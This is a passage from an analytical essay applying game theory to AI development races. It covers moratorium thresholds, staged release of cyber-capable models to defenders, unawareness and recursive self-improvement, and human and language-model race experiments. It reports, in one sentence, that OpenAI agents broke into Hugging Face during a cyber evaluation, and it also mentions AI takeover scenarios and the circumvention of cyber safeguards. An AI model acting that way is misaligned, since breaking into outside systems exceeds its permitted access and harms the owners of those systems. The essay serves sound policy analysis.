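where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures how unpredictable the contest is. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85, a 15% risk that they base on surveys of AI researchers.

A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs each state C. W is therefore how much winning matters, and C is the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe victory. Let q be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. It should then pause

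- if the other state pauses and C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1
- if the other state races and C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

It is therefore in competitors' own interest to pause when a catastrophe would be very damaging or when winning matters less. The table shows the results for a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ = 0.1.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
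|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | n/a | C above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | n/a | C above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | n/a | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

If two states are evenly matched, a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe victory is good gives them enough reason to pause together, but only if each trusts the other to pause. If the catastrophe is more than 8.9 times as bad, each would pause whatever the other did. When one state has a large lead, pausing no longer depends on trust, but the state behind can be tempted to race while the leader holds back.

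In these formulas, a "moratorium" means that both states pause, but one of them still wins superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe. The results therefore support slow, completely safe development more than they support a ban of unknown length. The states would have less reason to pause if pausing only reduced the risk, or if it meant that nobody won.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly regard a loss of control as costly, citing open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. These show growing concern, but they do not tell us whether any government's C is above or below 1.6. (Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.)

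All three models have only two players. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to leave less room for a moratorium. In Gan's race model, adding labs sometimes leads each lab to devote a smaller share of its computing power to capability research, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

### What a sudden jump would do

None of the three models includes a capability jump. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can't exceed a fixed speed, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose only once. What follows is therefore inference from the formulas, mostly using the example numbers above.

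*Racing to Ruin* proves that a higher hazard makes firms stop earlier and that stronger rivalry pushes the upper limit later. A jump in capability could raise the hazard or strengthen rivalry, and firms may well notice the new profits before the new danger. If a jump after two years doubled the hazard in the first example, the hazard would reach 0.89, above the 0.8 that progress adds to profits, and both firms would stop immediately. If the jump instead doubled what progress adds to profits, the upper limit would move from 3.5 to 5.2 years, and the chance of disaster by then would rise from 78% to 97%.

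For firms that keep pace with safety research, the main risk is that a jump puts them too far above the threshold. At a hazard of 20%, two such firms would begin to race if the jump left safety research more than 15 months behind. They would also race if old safeguards stopped working on the new models, since that moves the threshold back. But if the jump also raised the hazard to 30%, they would be willing to wait about two years for safety research to catch up. Whether they pause depends on how much danger the jump adds relative to how long safety research needs to catch up.

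A capability jump by one state changes its lead. Suppose C is 3 and two equal states have agreed to pause. If a jump raises the leader's chance of winning to 88%, the laggard does better by racing while the leader pauses, so the moratorium fails. If C is 4, the same jump makes the moratorium more secure, because the leader then does best by pausing whatever the laggard does, and the laggard prefers to pause too. A jump might also make the outcome of the race more predictable. If σ fell from 0.2 to 0.1, equal states would pause without trusting each other only if C were above 8.9, rather than 2.2.

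A sudden gain in capability can damage trust even if nobody has cheated, because from outside it may look like the result of secret racing. Suppose a firm thinks its rival has a 30% chance of being rational, and that a "crazy" rival is three times as likely to produce a sudden gain. When the firm sees such a gain, its estimate that the rival is rational falls to 12.5%. With a two-year delay in news, that fall moves the two firms from a situation where stopping first is worthwhile to one where racing forever is also an equilibrium. An embedded evaluator who could confirm that the rival had kept to the agreed amount of training would prevent much of this loss of trust.

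Even complete trust about the past would not give the other side more time to respond. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could overtake a paused leader in 4.4 months, but the agreement holds only if overtaking takes at least 6.9 months. A discovery that made the follower's research equally fast would therefore end the agreement immediately, unless monitoring became much cheaper.

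## Giving defenders access first

The timing models described so far assume that everyone outside the developer gets access to the AI model on the same date. A developer can also stage the release, giving the model first to some users, such as companies that maintain widely used software, and later to everyone else. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019.

Computer security already has a similar practice for individual flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maintainers and waits about 90 days before publishing the details. In that time the maintainers can write a patch to correct the program, and users can install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* argues that AI is shortening this head start. An attacker with a capable model can find the same flaw independently, or compare the patched program with the old one and work out within hours how to attack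 users who have not updated. The paper therefore considers giving defenders a head start with the AI model itself.

### The game step by step

The lab moves first and commits to a window of W weeks, during which the defender has the new model and the attacker does not. If W is zero, the release is public from the start. The lab can also keep the model from both sides, which the paper calls an embargo.

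The window determines what each side can do in each of 48 weeks. The defender has the new model throughout, unless there is an embargo. The attacker has the previous model until week W and the new one afterwards.

The two sides then race on each flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually over nine weeks. The attacker has to find the flaw and write a working attack, or exploit, and can then strike every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also build an exploit by studying it. Each side attempts one step a week, and its AI model determines its chance of success. A strike does damage in proportion to the share of users who still lack the patch.

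The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so the race has a single value when both play as well as they can. The paper finds this value by working backwards from the last week. Subtracting a small cost for each action the defender takes gives "defender welfare", which is negative because it consists of losses. For a public release or a head start, the lab chooses the W that maximises

lab's payoff = defender welfare − c × W

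where c is what each week of delay costs the lab. Under an embargo, the lab pays this cost for all 48 weeks.

### Why the gap matters more than the level

A step with a 0.25 chance of success each week takes four weeks on average, so adding up the average times for each side's steps gives a rough idea of who finishes first. According to the paper's estimates, moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview raises the weekly chance of finding a flaw from 0.22 to 0.31 and of writing an exploit from 0.14 to 0.26. The weekly chance of writing a patch rises from 0.24 to 0.31, and of testing it successfully from 0.29 to 0.37. Shipping the patch takes one week. The table applies these figures to a single flaw and leaves out exploits based on a shipped patch.

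| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks until patch ships | Weeks until exploit is ready | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 13.2 | 7.1 | Attacker, by 6.1 weeks |

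If both sides get Mythos Preview, the defender ships its patch three weeks sooner, but the attacker has an exploit ready four and a half weeks sooner, which doubles the attacker's lead. If only the defender gets it, the patch ships before the exploit is ready.

The full game gives a similar result. When both sides move together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but patches arrive sooner and each attack does less damage, so defender welfare hardly changes (from −13.79 to −13.22). When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, defender welfare rises to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26.

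*The Oracle's Gambit* attributes this to the defender having more steps to complete, but its estimates suggest a second cause, that recent models have helped attackers more. With GPT-4o on both sides, the same addition gives the defender a patch after 35 weeks and the attacker an exploit after 39. The attacker does not move ahead until Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview then nearly doubles the chance of writing an exploit but raises the chances of writing and testing a patch by less than a third. A future model that mainly improved patching could help defenders even if everyone got it on the same day, so a developer needs to know which steps a new capability speeds up before deciding who gets access first.

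### Where the numbers come from

The paper fixes the 48-week period, the number of flaws (at most three), and the speed at which users install patches, which it bases on the software sector's average of 63 days to repair a flaw. It varies the cost of delay and the cost of the defender's actions over a range, because no public data exist for either. Each model's weekly chances of success come from its panel of five "experts", such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by GPT-5.1. They all receive the same test results and the developers' own reports on their models.

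The next table shows the single-flaw results of the 150 draws for each step from one model to the next. The range covers the middle 80% of draws.

| New model (and the one before) | Draws in which a head start was best | Median window | Range | Reduction in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | 8–36 | 41% |
| Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 9–25 | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 2–15 | 14% |
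| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 9–15 | 23% |

Support for giving defenders a head start is weakest for Opus 4.6, which the panel could barely distinguish from its predecessor. The panel put the chance of writing an exploit at 0.12 for the older model and 0.14 for the newer, with a spread of 0.03 to 0.04 around each estimate. In about a third of random draws from these estimates, the older model would have the higher chance.

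With two flaws instead of one, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks (168 days). Compared with a public release, it improves defender welfare by 3.48 and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Using the paper's main value for the loss from delay, 0.05 a week, the lab loses 1.2 and is 2.28 better off overall. But adding one flaw doubled the window, and real defenders face thousands. The paper presents 168 days as approximate, and the direction of the result is much better supported than the length.

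The 95% figure may also be unreliable because one language model played all five roles, so their estimates are likely to share its errors. Drawing values from the spread between those estimates cannot reveal a shared error. Real experts, or measurements of how long each step takes, might give quite different windows.

The cost of delay is even less certain. The paper's value of 0.05 means that a week's delay costs the lab 5% of the damage from a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw. That value was chosen from the range where an invented pair of models gave a limited window, so that result was partly built in. For Mythos Preview, however, some head start was worthwhile at every cost examined.

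The lab in this game also counts every loss to defenders as its own. If it counted only a third of them, the 24-week window would bring it a benefit of 1.16 at a cost of 1.2, and it would do better to release to everyone at once than to wait that long. However, a developer may earn a good deal from defenders during the window, which would favour waiting. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

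### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It promised up to $100 million in free use and did not plan to release the model generally. In June it added about 150 organisations, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the aim as a "window of time" in which to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. *The Oracle's Gambit* gives very similar reasoning, but it appeared in July and used Glasswing as its example, so the match does not confirm the theory.

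Anthropic also departed from the theory by not setting a date for giving everyone the full model. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which made a Mythos-class model broadly available but blocked cyber work that could be used for attack as well as defence. It has kept this division since. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and only vetted organisations can use the version without the extra restrictions.

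OpenAI divided Astra in the same way from the start. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the first testers of its advanced cyber functions included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen access next through Daybreak Blue, the lower of two tiers for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue offers general models with fewer blocks on defensive work, while the higher tier, Red, offers models trained specifically for cyber work. Both tiers require identity checks, monitoring and a legal declaration about use.

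Withholding a function costs much less than withholding a whole model, because the developer can still sell everything else. In the game, a lower cost of delay makes a longer window worthwhile. But the window ends if someone gets around the safeguards that block the function. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood the reason to be a reported way around safeguards. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for all customers, so defenders using Mythos 5 lost access too. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

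The defender in the game gets everything the new model can do, but defenders using OpenAI's models often did not. In an OpenAI test of requests for advanced cyber work, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95%. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported in November that Astra with Blue access refused every task in a test of attacks over a network, while the new GPT-6 Cyber, available to selected Red customers, completed 95%.

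These tests concentrate on attack techniques, and OpenAI considers Blue sufficient for most defenders. Some security researchers disagree. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reported their complaint that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download open-weight models and remove the safeguards. If they are right, the gap for these defenders is smaller than the newest model's capability suggests, and may even favour the attacker.

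### Leaks, and defenders left off the list

The game has one defender, whose model is always at least as good as the attacker's. In reality there are many defenders, and most wait for access along with the attackers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview after the June expansion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools.

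Giving access first to companies that supply many others eases this problem, because a hospital benefits from a patch to its operating system even if it can't use the model that found the flaw. A hospital that runs its own software gets less help. It would be worst off if the model leaked (the last row of the first table), because the attacker would have the new model and the hospital would not. The attacker would then be 6.1 weeks ahead, about twice as far as after a public release.

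A longer list of partners leaves fewer defenders in that position but makes a leak more likely. If, for illustration, each organisation independently had a 0.5% chance of letting the model escape, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. To give more defenders the model's results without giving them the model, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in August in a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. Customers cannot ask the model for an exploit. This is probably the best way to reach many defenders quickly, although attackers can still learn from each patch where a flaw was.

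### A rival who releases to everyone

*The Oracle's Gambit* leaves out competition between labs. Suppose a lab plans a 24-week window, but a rival releases an equally capable model to everyone after ten weeks. The defenders' head start ends then, and holding the model back for the other 14 weeks doesn't help them. A lab that expected this would choose a shorter window, but it could still have good reason to give defenders the first ten weeks.

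In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. If so, a 24-week window starting in April would have ended before most of those models arrived. The forecast may have overestimated how long other companies would take, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored well above AISI's earlier trends.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) goes further and rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If attackers could already do as well with models on sale, restricting Mythos would give defenders no advantage. The strongest evidence against him comes from Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder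 the second time, so the figures do not show how much of the difference came from the model. Schneier also criticises Anthropic for withholding the data that would let outsiders check its claims.

### When defenders cannot patch quickly

A head start helps only if defenders finish repairs before it ends. By 22 May, Mythos Preview's users had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and that maintainers had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

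Part of the shortfall was temporary because the usual 90 days had not yet passed, and Anthropic may have missed some patches that maintainers did not announce. But Anthropic also accepted that checking and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. *The Oracle's Gambit* likewise finds that the speeds of writing and testing patches matter most for the defender, although it assumes that a better AI model raises both. If Mythos Preview sped up only the search for flaws, the defender in the earlier example would lose its lead. It would ship its patch after 11.8 weeks, while the attacker with Opus 4.6 would be ready after 11.7.

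Repairs go faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. A developer could therefore do more for open-source software by paying for repairs than by extending defenders' early access. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits for this work, and OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

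Biology is a harder case because software patches can't protect people from a pathogen. Anthropic also restricts Mythos 5.2's advanced biology functions to vetted researchers. But if a vaccine against a new pathogen took two years to develop and distribute, a 24-week head start would end long before the vaccine protected anyone, and attackers would get the capability while people were still exposed. Vetted access can still keep a dangerous function away from most people who would misuse it while researchers benefit from it. That is a reason to keep the restriction until other protections exist, rather than end it on a date based on how quickly software can be repaired.

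## How equilibrium reasoning holds up when the game changes

The models of release dates, safety spending and joint pauses described so far are equilibrium models, so they assume that the players know what game they are playing. A capability jump can change the game partway through. It can alter the payoffs, and the players may disagree about how much. It can also give a player a move that nobody had considered.

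### A game with a disaster cost

In the earlier game between firms A and B, both go fast, although both would do better if both were careful. Now suppose that each fast firm creates a risk of disaster that costs each firm c on average. For example, a 1% chance of losing 100 makes c equal to 1. If both firms are fast, each loses 2c on average.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | −c, 4 − c |
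| **A is fast** | 4 − c, −c | 2 − 2c, 2 − 2c |

A firm with a careful rival gets 3 from care and 4 − c from speed, so care is better if c is above 1. A firm with a fast rival gets −c from care and 2 − 2c from speed, so care is better only if c is above 2. The outcome therefore depends on the size of c:

- Below 1, both firms race.
- Between 1 and 2, there are two equilibria (leaving aside random choices). Each firm does best to copy what it expects the other to do.
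- Above 2, both firms are careful, whatever they expect of each other.

When the disaster cost c is between 1 and 2, A's better choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to be careful. If A puts that probability at p, care is better than speed by c − 2 + p. Care is therefore better only if p is above 50% when c is 1.5, and above 80% when c is 1.2.

A more dangerous technology can leave both firms better off. When c is 0.5, they race and get 1 each. If a jump raises c to 2.5 and both firms notice, they are careful and get 3 each. If the jump raises c only to 1.5, racing is still an equilibrium, and two firms that are used to racing may continue and get −1 each.

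### When the firms disagree about the jump

Suppose the jump raises c from 0.5 to 2.5, but only A notices. A is careful and B goes fast. Each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Instead, B gets 1.5 and A gets −2.5, so B's mistake lowers its own payoff by 1.5 and A's by 5.5. A cannot protect itself by going fast too, because it would then get −3.

If c rises to 1.5, a firm that underestimates the danger can also change what its rival does. If A estimates c correctly but B puts it at 0.8, B goes fast. If A knows B's estimate, A does best to go fast too, although it would have been careful if B had also estimated c correctly and A had trusted B to be careful.

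Even tiny disagreements about c can change whether firms race. Suppose each firm privately estimates c with a small error, equally likely to be too high or too low, and has no other information about c. A firm whose estimate is just above 1 would be careful only if it were almost certain that its rival would be too. But the rival's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher, and any firm with an estimate below 1 races, so this firm races too. A firm with a slightly higher estimate can foresee this and also races, and the argument continues up to 1.5, where a 50% chance of a careful rival is just enough. The same reasoning, working down from firms with estimates above 2, shows that every firm with an estimate above 1.5 is careful.

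Game theorists call this a global game. Both firms could be careful if they both knew that c was exactly 1.3, but they race if each has only a good private estimate of 1.3. This result is a poor forecast because it relies on a long chain of reasoning about what the other firm thinks, which real executives may not follow. It still shows how much an equilibrium can depend on what firms know about each other's estimates.

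A jump may also raise the reward for speed. If c rises to 2.5 and the lone fast firm's payoff before the disaster cost rises from 4 to 6, that firm gets 3.5, more than the 3 it would get by being careful. If both firms are fast, each gets −3, so a firm with a fast rival still does better by being careful and getting −2.5. In equilibrium, one firm is fast and the other careful, and each wants to be the fast one.

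This also changes what a firm gains by moving first. If a firm publicly chose care, its rival would do the same with c at 1.5 and the old reward, but would speed up with the larger danger and the larger reward.

### Moves that nobody had considered

In these examples, both firms at least know all the possible moves. The same was true of the players in Lohn's game, where one player gained Dynamite. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* examines what happens when players find out about new moves by playing. The paper distinguishes learning, which rules out some of the possibilities a player had in mind, from discovery, which adds a possibility she had never thought of.

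In the paper's simplest example, a principal can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two things the agent might do, and both would leave her better off than doing the job herself. But the agent has a third option she has never considered, which gives him 10 and her nothing.

To complete the example with invented numbers, suppose the principal gets 5 by doing the job herself and either 6 or 8 if the agent behaves as she expects. She delegates because even 6 is better than 5. The agent then takes the third option, which she did not know about. Both have acted rationally given what they knew, and the earlier definitions of equilibrium for such games all select this outcome. But the principal now knows about the third option, so if the situation arises again, she does the job herself and gets 5.

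The first outcome was not stable, because playing the game changed one player's beliefs about what the game was. The paper calls such a game "self-destroying". In a "self-confirming" game, rational play reveals nothing that would change any player's view of the situation. OpenAI was in a similar position to the principal when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Before that, a developer could set a hard test and expect the model either to pass or to fail. Afterwards, a developer deciding whether to run such a test also had to consider that the model might break into an outside system.

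Players do not always discover everything that matters. In a second example, the principal also has a move that the agent doesn't know about. If the agent does the ordinary work, she can then take a further step that gives both of them 12. Unaware of this, the agent takes his 10. The principal learns what he can do, realises that he will do it again, and stops delegating, so the agent never finds out about the 12.

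This second game does reach a stable state, but both players are worse off there because the agent does not know about a move available to the principal. She would gain by telling the agent about it, but she has no way to do so in the example. Two developers could be stuck in the same way if one knew a cheap method of proving that it had paused and the other had never heard of it. Experience would not reveal the method, because the firms would never reach the point of using it.

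The paper proves that rational play in any finite game of this kind can lead, through a series of discoveries, to a game with a stable equilibrium. This gives AI developers limited reassurance, because the proof assumes that all moves exist from the start and players only discover them, whereas a capability jump creates new moves. The proof also assumes that players can play again after a bad surprise, and that they care only about the current round and so do not experiment to learn something useful for later. Developers do experiment when they test a model before release, and this is probably their best way to discover a move before it does serious harm.

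### Whether to start self-improvement

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) applies game theory to a case where the players may not be able to describe the outcome. Conitzer asks what recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would produce, while Cunningham and colleagues, like Tadepalli, ask whether it would keep accelerating.

In October 2026 he attended an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, where his working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start. The suggestions ranged from repairing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions differed so much because people had different outcomes in mind. He describes three levels:

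- AI remains mostly digital and resembles today's systems, but is much better at tasks such as hacking and proving theorems.
- AI acts directly in the physical world, for example by running factories that build robots, but people can still understand its reasoning.
- AI thinks about the world in ways that people can't follow, so they see things change without understanding what is happening.

A condition that suits one level may be useless at another. Secure software would help against a very capable hacker but might do little against an AI that controlled its own factories. At the third level, people could not judge the AI's plans even if it asked for their opinion. Conitzer doesn't know of anyone who has worked out which level to expect or what it would depend on. He wants a coherent way to think about these questions before anyone starts the process.

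His evidence that no clear framework exists is mostly his own impression, plus one working group whose members were already sceptical. But a theory of how fast AI improves would not provide that framework, because it would not predict what the improved AI would do. For a developer, the third level is close to unawareness, because the developer cannot assign a payoff to an outcome that nobody can understand.

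Conitzer then sets the problem aside and assumes that one number, r, is the expected damage to each of two players when one of them starts the process. A player gains 1 from starting but gets no benefit when the other player starts. If neither starts, both get zero. Some people at the event had called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, while others disagreed. Conitzer shows that whether it is one depends on r and on whether the risks add up when both players start.

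If the risks add up, two players who both start get 1 − 2r each. If self-improvement is dangerous either for everyone or for no one, the risks do not add up, and both get 1 − r. Conitzer expects the truth to lie between these two cases. He works through several values of r, and the table gives the ranges that follow from his payoffs. The middle column adds an intermediate case, where a second start adds half as much damage as the first.

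| What the players do | Risks add up | Second start adds half | Risks do not add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start, and both gain | r below 0.5 | r below 0.67 | r below 1 |
| Both start, but both would prefer that neither did | r from 0.5 to 1 | r from 0.67 to 1 | never |
| Either both start or neither does | never | r from 1 to 2 | r above 1 |
| Neither starts | r above 1 | r above 2 | never |

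The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only in the second row. When the risks are not additive, that row is empty, and starting remains the best reply to a player who has already started, however large r is. As in the "suicide region", a player that expects to face the catastrophe risk anyway gains nothing by holding back. Trust can still keep the players from starting. A player does better not to start if it thinks the probability that the other will refrain is above 1/r. This threshold is 67% when r is 1.5 but only 10% when r is 10.

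Risks can overlap even if the two processes fail independently, because either failure would cause the same disaster for both players. If each process has a 10% chance of causing it, the combined risk is 19%, almost the sum of the two. If each has a 60% chance, the combined risk is 84%, so starting the second process adds only 24 percentage points. A second careless player therefore adds a smaller share of its own risk to the total when a disaster is already more likely.

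Conitzer compares the case without added risk to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone. But if one tenant does, the other may as well do the same, since the whole house would burn in either case. He suggests the tenants could reach this situation out of habit, if they had always used tiny candles and now only large ones were available. AI developers may similarly expect each other to press ahead because that is what they did with less dangerous technology.

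### A race played by people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

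Choosing Unsafe put the winner, but not the loser, at risk of losing everything she had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group of players. If it was 60% and the winner had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds, she had a 40% chance of losing those earnings.

Suppose players can choose only between always Safe and always Unsafe, and let m be the maximum risk. Against a player who always chooses Safe, Safe earns 59 units on average and Unsafe earns 121.6 × (1 − m), so Safe is the better reply when m is above 51.5%. Against a player who always chooses Unsafe, Safe earns 5.4 and Unsafe earns 68 × (1 − m), so Unsafe is the better reply when m is below 92.1%. Between those two values, all-Safe and all-Unsafe races are both equilibria, as in the two-firm game when c is between 1 and 2.

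But these results change when the players have more strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han added two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these added, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival wins, with a 10% risk of losing her earnings. She gets about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for a tie.

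They also built an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. The evolutionary predictions in the next table come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), which used the model's main setting, where differences in earnings strongly affect which strategies players copy. The last column gives people's average share of Unsafe choices from the second round onwards.

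| Maximum risk | Equilibrium with two strategies | Equilibrium with four strategies | Unsafe choices in the evolutionary model | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All Unsafe | All Unsafe | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | All Unsafe or all Safe | All Unsafe | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | All Unsafe or all Safe | All Safe | 2% | 56% |

With four strategies, theory predicts a complete change of behaviour between 60% and 90%, but people behaved almost identically at those two levels. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered this comparison and found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

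With two strategies, a player at 60% should choose Safe only if she thinks her rival is at least 68% likely to do the same, while at 90% a probability of 3% is enough. The list of equilibria is the same in both cases, but that doesn't explain the result, because if people had responded strongly to this incentive, they would have played much more safely at 90%.

The evolutionary model fits the data better when players pay little attention to earnings. In the best-fitting version, a player has only a 52% chance of copying a strategy that earns 10 units more, barely better than a coin toss. That version reproduces the general pattern, but largely because it lacks the sharp predictions that made the theory useful.

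People chose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10%, as theory suggests, but the differences are no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and 69% of its analysed players were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

Their other main findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed. A player was more likely to choose Unsafe if her rival had just done so. In the regression with all interactions, the odds were about 90% higher for a player who had last chosen Safe and was neither unusually far ahead nor behind. In the planned regression, which allows each pair to have its own general level of risk-taking, the increase is about a third and not quite statistically significant. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between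 pairs.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was significant only in some versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those further ahead seem to have been slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt others too. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a private gamble during a race, but not whether they would hold back to protect others.

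### The same race played by language models

Pham and colleagues, including both researchers from the human experiment, had seven language models play the race. If models behaved as people do, researchers could use them to test many more versions of the race than they could afford to run with people.

The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose it 83% of the time. People chose it 56% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was close to people at 54%, but its patterns of play differed from theirs. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves, they found 11 common types. People produced all 11, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

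Small changes to the instructions could also reverse a result. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, a pattern that resembles fear of falling behind. When the instructions gave each company's executive one of the two highest settings on a risk scale, the model chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

A model may not understand the game it is playing. Pham and colleagues audited one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not audit the other models in the same way, and more capable ones may do much better. Still, plausible moves do not show that a model understands the incentives. This is another reason for caution about *The Oracle's Gambit*, which relied on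 a language model to play its panel of experts, although estimating probabilities is a different task from playing a race.

### Open-ended simulation games

People in the race experiment could only choose Safe or Unsafe, but players in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about advanced AI, can propose almost any action. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens.

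The companies usually raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally, and some put it off until they were close to building the most advanced AI. Teams signed agreements to slow down and then secretly broke them. Governments that negotiated at the last minute usually failed to reach a satisfactory deal, and those that signed one often cheated. Often, several teams completed the most advanced AI on the final turn, so one unsafe system could ruin the outcome for everyone.

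In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The race models described earlier let a follower speed up, wait or copy the leader, but not attack it. Like testing a model, playing an open-ended game can therefore reveal a move before someone uses it in reality. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, spent years building trust and agreed on strict verification.

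These games are much more useful for identifying possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most participants came from groups with an interest in AI, and players had no real money or power at stake.

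Some of the patterns also came partly from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues set the game up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually fell behind. A workshop also has to end, which may encourage a final-turn rush that would not happen in an industry with no known end date.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

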